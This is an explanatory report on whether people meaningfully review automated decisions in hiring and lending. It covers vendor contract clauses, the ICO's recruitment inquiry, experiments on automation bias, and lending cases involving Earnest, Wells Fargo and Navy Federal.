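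Lending differs from hiring partly because a borrower who is approved in minutes has no reason to want a person involved, while hiring vendors have to reassure employers who worry about discrimination claims.

### From control to review

Buyers never have to use the software's advice. Greenhouse calls its AI features "voluntary and optional", and Employ's AI features process no customer data until the customer enables them. Recruiters can also disregard the software while it is running. Eightfold (2025), in a public explanation of its matching model, says that recruiters "can hire anyone they choose" and can view candidates in any order. A short demonstration would prove all of this, but it would still be true if a recruiter always started at the top of the list and stopped when the job was filled.

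Vendors' statements about control are often taken to imply that someone reviewed each applicant. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The buyer can ignore the score.
2. So the buyer makes the decision.
3. So a person reviewed the applicant.

The first step is usually correct, although ignoring the score may be expensive. An employer with 10,000 applications would have to find another way to sort them or pay someone to read them all.

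The second claim is correct in that the buyer is responsible for the outcome. To support it, Hirevue cites data protection law, under which the employer is the "controller" because it decides why and how to process personal data. But a company can be a controller even if software makes all its decisions. The UK and EU restrictions on solely automated decisions apply to controllers, and would be pointless if being a controller guaranteed human involvement.

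The last step does not follow, because the buyer is an organization and can decide through a software setting, without any of its staff considering the applicant. Staff may also have the power to open a file but never open it, like the recruiter who reads only the top 40 of 1,000 applications.

The plaintiffs in a class action filed in January 2026 allege that Eightfold discarded low-ranked candidates before a person saw their applications, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). If "discarded" means that the software removed the candidates, the allegation contradicts Eightfold's statement that recruiters can view candidates in any order. If it means that their applications sat unread at the bottom of a list, the allegation and the statement could both be true.

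The vendor's best reply is that it cannot see or control what its customers do. Hirevue doesn't employ the recruiters and can't know what they discuss in a meeting or read on paper. If it promised that someone would read every application, it would be promising what other companies' staff will do. It is more honest to put the duty in the customer's part of the contract, where the people who can perform it will find it.

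Vendors have a good reason not to guarantee human review if they can't see how customers use their product, but they can see some of it. Eightfold promises that its service can "automatically log human decisions made", and Hirevue's agreement refers to technical logs and usage information. A log of decisions would at least reveal mass rejections. Vendors also design the screen, so they decide whether a recruiter can reject a whole list with one click. A vendor that can't see what its customers do has no basis for assuring the public that people review every case.

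### Who pays

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually including legal costs, if a third party sues. It determines which company pays if a rejected applicant sues, but it does not stop the applicant from suing either one.

Vendors mostly limit their indemnities to intellectual property. Workday and Eightfold will defend a customer against a claim that the software infringes a patent or copyright, but their standard indemnities don't cover discrimination claims. Hirevue also covers claims arising from its own fraud, willful misconduct and violations of law. In return, its customer covers claims arising from the customer's hiring activities, settings and use of the service. A discrimination suit could fall under both indemnities, and the two companies would then have to argue about whose conduct caused it.

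Greenhouse's customers must indemnify it for claims that arise from their failure to comply with laws on AI in hiring. Viventium's contract specifically includes failure to "perform human review." Its indemnity applies even if the claim alleges that the AI contributed to the harm. The only exception is for claims that a final judgment attributes solely to Viventium's willful misconduct, and even then only where the law prohibits indemnification. So if an applicant sues and nobody reviewed the application, the vendor can cite the customer's broken promise to review and demand that the customer pay, even if the vendor never checked whether reviews took place.

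Liability caps limit what the customer can recover from the vendor. Hirevue, Eightfold and Workday generally cap their liability at the fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions. Hirevue's cap also covers its indemnities, and the clause sets no equivalent cap for the customer. Viventium's cap is three months' fees for the AI feature involved in the claim or $10,000, whichever is less. An employer that pays $2,000 a month for the feature could recover at most $6,000, which might not cover the first week's legal fees in a discrimination suit. If the feature has no separate fee, the cap is $1,000.

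Older vendor contracts may not cover claims that the vendor is liable as the employer's agent. The court in *Mobley* has let claims proceed on this theory. Creel and Rynarzewska warn in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* that indemnity clauses written before the theory emerged "almost certainly do not address it".

### Who can get the records

Even a buyer that carried out reviews may have trouble proving it. Hirevue's customers can export their customer data, which includes the reviewer's comments and ratings, but Hirevue owns the outputs, technical logs and usage information. An employer might therefore be able to export a recruiter's comment but not the log showing when the recruiter opened the interview. Eightfold similarly distinguishes data the customer uploaded from data about how people used the product. Greenhouse's customers, by contrast, own the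 outputs, including scores.

Contracts also limit how long customers can retrieve their records. Hirevue stores customer data for two years by default and may then delete it, though customers can change the period. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, according to Sharma's *What the Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records* (2026). A California employer that kept Hirevue's default could therefore lose records it must keep by law. When a contract ends, Eightfold's customers have 30 days to retrieve their data. Viventium makes customers responsible for exporting any records they may need. It has no duty to reconstruct records it no longer keeps, and it may charge for preserving records for a lawsuit.

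Evidence is even harder for applicants to get. Sharma reports that in May 2026 the *Mobley* court declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday legally controlled it. A vendor can therefore host the evidence without having to produce it, and an applicant may have to seek it from each employer separately. Sharma also points out that a decision nobody recorded can't be reconstructed later, even if an indemnity covers the legal costs.

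### Laws that limit what a contract can shift

Under Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which became law in 2026 as Public Act 26-15, using automated technology is not a defense to a complaint of employment discrimination, according to the law firm Shipman & Goodwin. That rule covers the employer's liability to the applicant and does not itself prevent the employer and the vendor from dividing the cost of a complaint by contract. The law also requires developers to give buyers the information they need to comply, according to a summary on Mondaq, and only the state's attorney general can enforce its provisions on automated decisions.

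From January 1, 2027, Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 voids any clause that indemnifies a vendor or buyer for its "own acts or omissions" when these violate the state's discrimination laws through covered software, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Each company is responsible in proportion to its fault. If a court found an employer 70% at fault and the vendor 30%, the vendor could not use an indemnity to pass its 30% to the employer. An employer that skipped its reviews could not pass its share to the vendor either. Viventium's indemnity, which applies even when its AI contributed to the harm, looks partly unenforceable in such a case.

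The restriction does not protect a buyer that used the software in a way "not intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted", as long as the vendor supplied the required documentation. This makes clauses on human review more important, because a vendor whose terms require meaningful human involvement can argue that an employer with no human involvement used the product in an unintended way and must honor the indemnity.

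The employer can respond by pointing to how the vendor marketed and configured the product, since the exception refers to both as well as to the contract. If the vendor advertised a large drop in manual reviews, as Workday does, or supplied a button that rejects a whole page of applicants, the employer can argue that it used the software much as the vendor sold it.

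## What recruiters do with the scores

Vendors' contracts leave the review of applicants to the buyer's staff, and outsiders rarely see how those staff do it. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 report on its inquiry into automated recruitment, gives the fullest account. More than 30 employers took part in the inquiry voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026.

### The ICO's findings on employers

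Most of these employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand. The employers argued that this manual selection was meaningful human involvement.

The ICO mostly disagreed. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers prioritized the top scorers and, for the rest, either passed on the software's result or did nothing. The ICO therefore concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

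Its main case study is the manager described earlier, who concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones, so the red rejections count as solely automated. The tool also gives the manager a copy of each candidate's answers. The manager therefore has the training, authority and evidence, which are most of what the legal tests require, but doesn't use them on the red candidates.

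The ICO doesn't classify decisions about amber candidates, some of whom the manager may review. By its reasoning, whether each decision was automated would depend on whether the manager considered that candidate's answers. An employer in this position could not say how many of its rejections were automated unless it knew which files the manager had opened.

The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter whose tool analyzes answers to interview questions and ranks the candidates. The tool does much the same job as in the first example, but this recruiter reviews every candidate's scores and profile, including the answers of those ranked lowest. The recruiter can also consult CVs and other material, and weighs the tool's recommendations before deciding whether each candidate goes forward. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement.

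That reading takes time, and employers buy these tools to save time. The ICO saw this tension most clearly when employers rejected people. In its advice to applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO warns that an employer may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before a recruiter can review it.

Under the ICO's approach, employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about a candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

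### How far those findings go

The ICO describes the inquiry as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident in their practices than most, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but nobody has checked. The ICO named no employers or tools and did not study outcomes, so we can't tell from its findings whether managers missed good candidates whose applications they didn't read.

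The ICO reports its findings with words such as "most", "many" and "frequently", and does not say how many employers each one refers to. Its clearest figure is the 16 employers that were probably automating decisions. According to *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO wrote to all of them, and they have committed to acting on its recommendations.

Survey figures depend on what employers say about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a UK government survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. That survey covered every use of AI, not just hiring. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The results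 are compatible, since an employer can check the candidates it advances and let the software reject the others. The manager in the ICO's case study could also truthfully report checking the outputs.

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited vendors of recruitment tools with their consent and issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*. The ICO (2024) announced that the vendors had accepted all the recommendations at least in part. The audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*.

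During those audits, the ICO noticed that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions, although many vendors had not designed or marketed their tools for that purpose. The later inquiry suggested that employers were using the scores this way. The ICO now expects vendors to review the design and marketing of their tools, and a vendor would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee this use.

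### How recruiters describe their own work

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. Nearly all felt that they controlled their hiring decisions, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

One recruiter used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, and said "I can almost blindly move those 15%" to an interview because they had passed the bot. The recruiter still felt in control, reasoning that they were responsible for the bot and that it did only what it was told. Vendors' statements also encourage people to treat control of a tool as if it were review of its decisions. Another recruiter used an AI tool for the first screening and saw no need to double-check whom it filtered out. This is more serious, because a candidate who is wrongly filtered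 out never reaches an interview where someone could notice the mistake.

The software also shaped the material that people reviewed. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarize interviews. One recruiter put the AI's summary in the candidate's file for the hiring manager and said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the transcript, so a hiring manager could read the whole file and know the interview only through that summary.

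Twenty-two interviews can't show how common these practices are. Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people to find 19 of their participants, and recruited only people who had used generative AI in hiring. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. But people usually describe their own work favorably, especially to strangers, so participants who admit to not checking are fairly believable.

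### An experiment with biased recommendations

To find out whether a recruiter would have chosen differently without the software, researchers have to vary its advice and keep the candidates the same, which they can't do through interviews. "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible," says Aylin Caliskan in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), so Caliskan's team ran an online experiment.

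Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analyzed 1,526 choices by 528 people in the United States. For each choice, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and pick three candidates to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. A separate group of people rated these four as about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so a participant who picked only qualified candidates had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

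Participants first chose without any advice. They then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided, in random order. The researchers simulated the software so that they could set the size of the bias, and based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked resumes. These are the results for the higher-paid jobs:

| Software's advice | How often the software favored White candidates | How often participants did |
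|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group recommended | 0% | 9% |

When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. When it recommended only White or only non-White candidates, participants departed from its recommendations slightly. The pattern was the same for lower-paid jobs, where participants favored White candidates 85% of the time when the software recommended only White candidates and 14% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates.

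These effects are very large, but they apply to close calls. Since the four candidates were about equally good, following the software was a reasonable way to break a tie on any single choice, and the bias became visible only across many choices. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer won't remove a bias from the software's advice, but only weak evidence on whether a reviewer would follow a low score and reject someone whose resume clearly contradicts it. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, and Wilson and colleagues discarded the roughly 15% of rounds in which a participant picked that candidate anyway.

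The participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Their opinion of the software did not reliably predict whether they followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated the recommendations as poor quality still shifted their choices for higher-paid jobs about 45 percentage points towards the other group when the software recommended only that group.

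Taking an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before screening candidates might reduce bias. The university reports a 13% reduction among participants who did so. In the paper, the order of the tasks mattered, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Employers probably need more evidence before relying on such a test.

### Why reviewers go along with the software

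*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) uses a definition of automation bias from earlier research that covers two errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong suggestion even though other information contradicts it. In hiring, a recruiter makes an omission error by never opening the file of a strong candidate with a low score, and a commission error by reading the strong CV but rejecting the candidate because of the score.

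Laboratory experiments usually show participants every candidate, so they mostly test something like the second error, following the score even after seeing the file. The ICO's red candidates suffered mainly from the first, not having their files opened at all. Requiring managers to open every file would therefore solve only part of the problem, since the Washington participants had all the resumes on the screen and still followed the software.

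A ranked list encourages the first error because recruiters naturally start at the top and stop when they have enough good candidates. This excludes the people further down, even though nobody has judged them to be worse. A large number of applications can add to the pressure to stop early. The field experiment in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), run on the micro1 platform, drew 34,493 applications for a single junior engineering position. The paper calls some filtering by rule of thumb "unavoidable" when a recruiter receives thousands of applications, and says the recruiter might concentrate on candidates above the platform's pass mark.

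Lack of time makes both errors more likely. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) draws on a psychological theory that people examine evidence carefully when they have the time and motivation, and otherwise use shortcuts. A fit score gives recruiters a convenient shortcut. The Washington participants had an average of 48 seconds per resume, which the researchers chose to resemble real screening. But everyone had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how much an extra minute would have helped. Employers add to the pressure when they measure output. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that using AI "to be more productive" would be a corporate goal for the next year.

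Once a reviewer looks at a candidate, the score can act as an anchor, meaning the reviewer starts from it and adjusts too little. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 German speakers to check a simulated hiring tool that scored eight applicants for each of two jobs. Participants could raise or lower any score. In one version, equally qualified applicants got nearly equal scores. In the other, applicants with Turkish names and photos scored 10 points lower than equally qualified German ones.

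About 60% of the people who saw the biased version did not report noticing the bias. They still changed the scores more than the group with the fair version did, though the effect was small but statistically significant. Judging by the paper's averages, they narrowed the gap between matched German and Turkish applicants by about four points more than the other group, undoing less than half of a 10-point penalty. This fits anchoring, but other explanations are possible because no group scored the applicants from scratch. Most participants had no experience in human resources, and the applicant profiles contained very little information, so participants had little to go on besides the score.

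A bulk-reject button makes it easier to reject candidates without reading their files. A manager who rejects people one at a time at least sees each name and might stop at a surprising one. With a button that rejects a whole page, rejecting a hundred people takes no more effort than rejecting one, and reading any of the files is extra work. None of these experiments gave participants such a button, so its effect is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

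Finally, recruiters usually face no penalty for agreeing with the software. If they reject a good candidate with a low score, nobody finds out. If they advance the same person and the interview goes badly, a hiring manager may ask why they ignored the score. Disagreeing also takes longer, because the recruiter has to find a reason.

Telling people they are responsible may not be enough to change this. Kupfer and colleagues had participants select applicants with the help of an imperfect AI dashboard. They warned one group that the system could make errors, reminded another that its members were responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information. The warning led people to check more, but the reminder did not. Clauses that make the employer "fully responsible" for decisions, and policies that repeat this to recruiters, resemble the reminder much more than the warning.

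Still, a reminder in an experiment has no consequences. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator research in which holding people responsible for their performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. Accountability might work in hiring too if someone examined recruiters' rejections. Checking also seems worth encouraging, because participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and those participants may simply have been better at the task.

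### When reviewers improved the result

The best evidence that professional recruiters correct software comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore before searching for themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analyzed 58,765 of these jobs over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*.

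The gender balance ratio is the rate at which available women were selected divided by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.7 means women's chances were 70% of men's. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. When recruiters reviewed the list and chose whom to contact from it, it was 0.791. They then found more candidates by searching the database, and the ratio for everyone they contacted on those jobs was 0.854. On jobs where they ignored the software's list, it was 0.813.

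The last comparison is the least reliable because recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often based on how hard the vacancy was or its industry. The difference between 0.854 and 0.813 may partly reflect the kinds of jobs. Comparing the software and the recruiters on the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, so the review still improved the balance considerably.

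Working conditions may partly explain why these recruiters corrected the software when the Washington participants copied it. They were professionals assembling a list of about 15 to 25 good candidates, not trying to get through a pile of applications. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per job in the search results and opened about 24. The search results also hid names, photos and gender, so a recruiter could not easily favor men or women directly. The gender balance improved at each stage, from the candidates they viewed to the ones they opened and then the ones they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more careful consideration leads to fairer results.

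The candidates recruiters found through their own searches, outside the recommended list, had a ratio of 0.876, the highest of any group. For an employer with ranked applications, the nearest equivalent to these searches is opening files that the software placed low.

Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters' choices were better in other ways. Since these recruiters were choosing whom to invite, it also provides little evidence about how carefully anyone rejects applicants. Kaya works for Jobindex.

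### When human judgment made it worse

Human changes can also make hiring worse. Aka and colleagues summarize a 2017 study by Hoffman and colleagues of managers who could overrule the results of a job test. Those who did hired people who stayed for less time than the algorithm's choices would have. Aka and colleagues also summarize a 2020 study by Cowgill, in which a machine-learning resume screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did and gave more interviews to people with unusual backgrounds. Length of employment is only one measure of a good hire, but an employer can't assume that a high override rate (the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change) is a good sign.

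Recruiters may also decide better with the software's information than without it. In the first of their two experiments, Aka and colleagues had micro1's AI interview 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs. They randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the resume and a resume score, or to one who also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed the interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

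The 17.5-point difference has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. The second experiment, with the 34,493 applications, found a 20-point difference, but its standard error of 11.8 is too large to rule out no effect. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with micro1, which has an interest in the result.

The recruiters seem to have achieved this without examining the interviews themselves. Each report linked to the interview's video and transcript, but recruiters typically did not use the links. This contradicts micro1's public claim that every transcript and recording is reviewed, unless someone else reviewed them or the practice has since changed.

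Trusting the report may not have made the recruiters' decisions much worse. An independent expert who scored 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the software's judgments on whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. A buyer may get better hires from software whose output nobody checks, but it would still be wrong to tell applicants that a person reviewed their interviews.

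Good software may make reviewers worse. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Employers usually look for experience first when choosing a reviewer, but this result suggests that experience won't keep someone alert.

Not every recruiter trusts the software. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) contrasts automation bias with "algorithm aversion", a general distrust of algorithms and a preference for human advice. According to Kaya and Bogers, recruiters in its experiment trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an algorithm. But the Washington participants who thought poorly of the recommendations were still influenced by them.

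Recruiters who distrust the scores don't necessarily review applicants carefully. Several recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they suspected applicants of using AI to match their resumes to the job description, and that they relied on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks" in response. One treated bold type in a resume as a warning sign. A recruiter who rejects a highly scored applicant over bold type has overruled the software, but the review has left the applicant worse off.

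## Where people review loan decisions, and where they do not

Lenders have less reason than employers to claim that a person made the decision. For most loans, US federal law lets software reject an applicant without human involvement, as long as the lender can give specific reasons. Some lenders even advertise how little human work their approvals need. People still handle many loan applications, but mostly those the software could not decide or a colleague wants to treat as an exception. A claim of human review therefore means little unless the lender says which applications people reviewed.

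### Which applications reach a person

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that closed the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's investigation of the private student lender Earnest Operations, gives one of the more detailed public descriptions of a lender's process. It describes three stages. In the first two, called "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", the company applied both knockout rules and models. In the third, a model produced a risk score, which led to a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. For some years, underwriters could depart from that recommendation.

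Applicants who failed an early knockout rule never got that far. Until June 30, 2023, one such rule disqualified anyone without at least a green card. It applied before they had submitted a full application, and nobody assessed whether they could repay.

Mortgage lenders often send applications through an automated underwriting system run by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Fannie Mae's system returns results such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution". An approval means that the loan appears to meet the company's criteria. The lender must still check the documents, and its underwriter may refuse the loan if, for example, the payslips don't support the income on the form. In mortgage lending, a person therefore sometimes refuses an applicant whom the software approved, which rarely happens in automated hiring.

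These arrangements make any single figure for human review hard to interpret. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, and its software approves 600, refuses 300 and refers 100 to an underwriter who reads every one. Review coverage is 100% for referrals, 10% for all applications and zero for the software's refusals. If the underwriter approves 40 of the referred applications, the lender can truthfully say that human review led to 40 approvals, but this doesn't show whether someone should also have reviewed the 300 refusals.

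A lender could also count clerical work as review. The Earnest agreement guards against this by defining "Judgmental Underwriting" to require that a person exercise discretion in assessing creditworthiness. Checking an applicant's identity or income, validating documents and entering data don't qualify, however long they take.

### Reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, the reasons a US lender gives for refusing a loan must be specific. It can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the application did not meet the lender's internal standards.

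A lender can easily identify what lowered a score when a scorecard adds points for a few facts. This is harder with a model that has hundreds of inputs that affect one another. The lender then has to estimate how much each input contributed, and two reasonable methods of estimating this may give different main reasons for the same refusal.

The CFPB said in a 2022 circular on such models that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by pointing to the complexity of its model. A second circular, in 2023, said that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason isn't listed. Both circulars were guidance on existing law. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so a lender can more safely rely on the statute and the regulation than on any circular.

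On April 22, 2026, the bureau published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special-purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the rule, lists the same three changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Neither list includes a change to the duty to give reasons.

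The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the rule before the October lawsuit. Its complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), filed in Washington, DC, on May 27, argues that the bureau abandoned fifty years of consistent authority on disparate impact. The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. The suit attacks the same three changes, so lenders would still have to explain refusals even if either side won completely.

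A notice of refusal is useful to anyone investigating human review because the lender had to state its reasons before any dispute began. An investigator can compare those reasons with the score and the underwriter's notes. But software alone can produce a specific and accurate reason, so a good notice does not show that a person reviewed the application. A person can also give a false reason, which is part of what the Attorney General alleged about Earnest.

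### Earnest: overrides that nobody recorded

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) made the Earnest agreement public on July 10. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The Attorney General investigated the company's practices, quotes its policies, and refers to its internal messages, so the allegations are based on more than a rejected applicant's suspicion.

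Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. The Attorney General alleges that, in practice, ordinary underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018. The company had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them.

The underwriters had a five-page appendix of factors to consider, but nothing explained how to weigh one factor against another. Their judgment relied partly on a theory that certain degrees and careers predict a high income. For instance, an underwriter could offer someone at a top law firm better terms than the score supported. A single manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. Internal messages included discussions of underwriters' own biases and worries that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.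 Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

The Attorney General's complaint was almost the opposite of the ICO's complaint about employers. People at Earnest were using real discretion, and the alleged harm came from how unevenly they used it. A lender's reviewers could have authority and information and change outcomes, which would satisfy most of the legal tests for meaningful human review, and still treat similar borrowers differently.

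Underwriters' discretion may also have influenced later refusals that were fully automated. According to the Attorney General, people chose the variables and weights in Earnest's refinancing model without firm procedures for deciding whether those variables and weights predicted default. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions.

The case also concerned Earnest's notices of refusal. An employee who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu omitted some of the educational factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. When the true reason was missing, the employee picked a different one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When this model failed to find a specific reason, the company sent the application to an employee,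 who could not see why the software had refused it and had to infer the reason.

That employee was literally a human in the loop, but only wrote a reason for a refusal that had already happened. Anyone who later read the file would see a person's name beside a plausible reason and could easily mistake this for an underwriter's judgment.

The agreement requires Earnest to document every algorithmic and judgmental decision and keep the documentation for four years. For each application, the company must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. The record of how it used the prediction would separate a reviewer's decision from the software's. The Attorney General doesn't count the overrides or estimate how long underwriters spent on a file, so the allegations aren't enough to tell how common the problem was.

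### Hamburg: refusals with no human involvement

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 over credit card applications. The authority said the applications were refused "ohne menschliches Eingreifen" ("without human intervention"), as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*, the automated system turned down people with good credit scores.

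According to datenschutz notizen, the authority fined the company for answering applicants' questions about their refusals with boilerplate instead of meaningful information. The fine was not simply for leaving people out of the decisions. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) also describes a failure to meet the company's obligations under the GDPR. The law firm dates the authority's interim report on its 2025 fines to September 30, but the other two accounts give that as the date of the fine itself.

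None of the three accounts mentions the company claiming that a person had reviewed the applications. They also don't report whether an applicant asked for a person to intervene, which is a separate right under the GDPR. The case is therefore weak evidence about false claims of human review, but better evidence of what an automated lender owes its customers, because someone with good credit who gets a refusal and a form letter has no way to find the mistake.

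IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that Berlin's authority had earlier fined an unnamed bank €300,000 over a similar refusal of a credit card. Its commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies which automate decisions must justify them "in a valid and comprehensible manner". In both cities the refused customers, like Earnest's applicants, received explanations that did not make clear why they were refused. Regulators seem to find an inadequate explanation easier to establish than the quality of a review, since they need only the letter and the reasons the system actually used.

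### Wells Fargo: from "no supervision" to human underwriters

Eight Black and Latino borrowers accused Wells Fargo of discriminating in mortgage lending. Their complaint alleged that an automated underwriting system ran "without sufficient, or sometimes any, human supervision or involvement". By the time they asked to represent a class of at least 119,100 people, that allegation was largely absent from the argument.

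The bank answered with sworn declarations, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) describes. According to the declarations, CORE, the system the borrowers had challenged, was a workflow tool that moved a loan application along and displayed information. A separate program, the Risk Engine, placed each loan in a credit risk class. It ran tens of thousands of business rules, 14,000 of them in its largest component. The bank also used two scorecards called Enhanced Credit Score, each simple enough to fit on two or three sheets of paper. Underwriters could see some of these results, and short "risk insight" messages, while they worked. A senior vice president declared that "[u]nderwriting is done by human underwriters" and that the bank instructed them not to let the Risk Engine supersede their judgment.

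The borrowers did not dispute that people made the final decision, but argued that a policy can have a disparate impact even if it leaves some discretion. Their proposed damages classes still depended on the human step, because they consisted of minority applicants whom the bank refused after an automated system had approved them.

The borrowers argued that the software had influenced that later step. Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision* reports their claim that the Enhanced Credit Score put disproportionately many Black and Latino applicants in higher-risk classes, where underwriters examined them more closely. In hiring, a poor score tends to mean that nobody opens the file, but here it allegedly led underwriters to search harder for a reason to refuse. If so, the additional human review was part of the harm.

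Judge James Donato refused to certify the class on August 5, 2025. The borrowers' expert had found differences in approval rates that the main underwriting factors did not explain, and the bank's expert did not substantially disagree. But the borrowers had no classwide evidence that the CORE system and the score had caused the differences. The bank's expert argued that someone would have to read at least a sample of the files to tell why the bank had refused particular people.

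Human discretion also counted against the class. The borrowers had relied on an older case in which a court certified a class over discretionary loan pricing. Donato replied that the Supreme Court had since made such classes much harder to certify, and that Wells Fargo's underwriters plainly exercised discretion too. With hundreds of thousands of decisions at issue, the borrowers needed something to connect the reasons for them, and the underwriter's judgment in each file made that connection harder to find. The borrowers could still pursue their claims individually.

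The ruling establishes little about how underwriters reviewed loans in practice. The declaration describes what the bank told its underwriters to do, and the borrowers chose not to contest it. The order contains no evidence on how often underwriters departed from a risk class, how long they spent on a file, or which documents they opened. The undisputed facts are therefore consistent with an underwriter always following the risk class or ignoring it.

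Wells Fargo separately settled a suit in which shareholders accused it of mismanagement through discriminatory hiring and lending. Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo’s $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026) reports that in May a judge approved the $110 million settlement, which includes a $100 million fund for mortgage assistance. Its account of the terms does not mention how underwriters or recruiters reviewed applications.

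### Navy Federal: one algorithm or many loan officers

Nine borrowers brought a similar case against Navy Federal, the largest credit union in the United States, after CNN investigated its mortgage lending. CNN found that in 2022 Navy Federal approved 77% of White, 56% of Hispanic and 48% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans. The public data did not include credit scores, so the gap alone does not establish discrimination.

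The borrowers alleged that every applicant went through a "semi-automated" process built on a secret algorithm, and that loan officers had discretion over whether to approve a loan. A district judge let their individual disparate impact claims continue but struck the class allegations before discovery.

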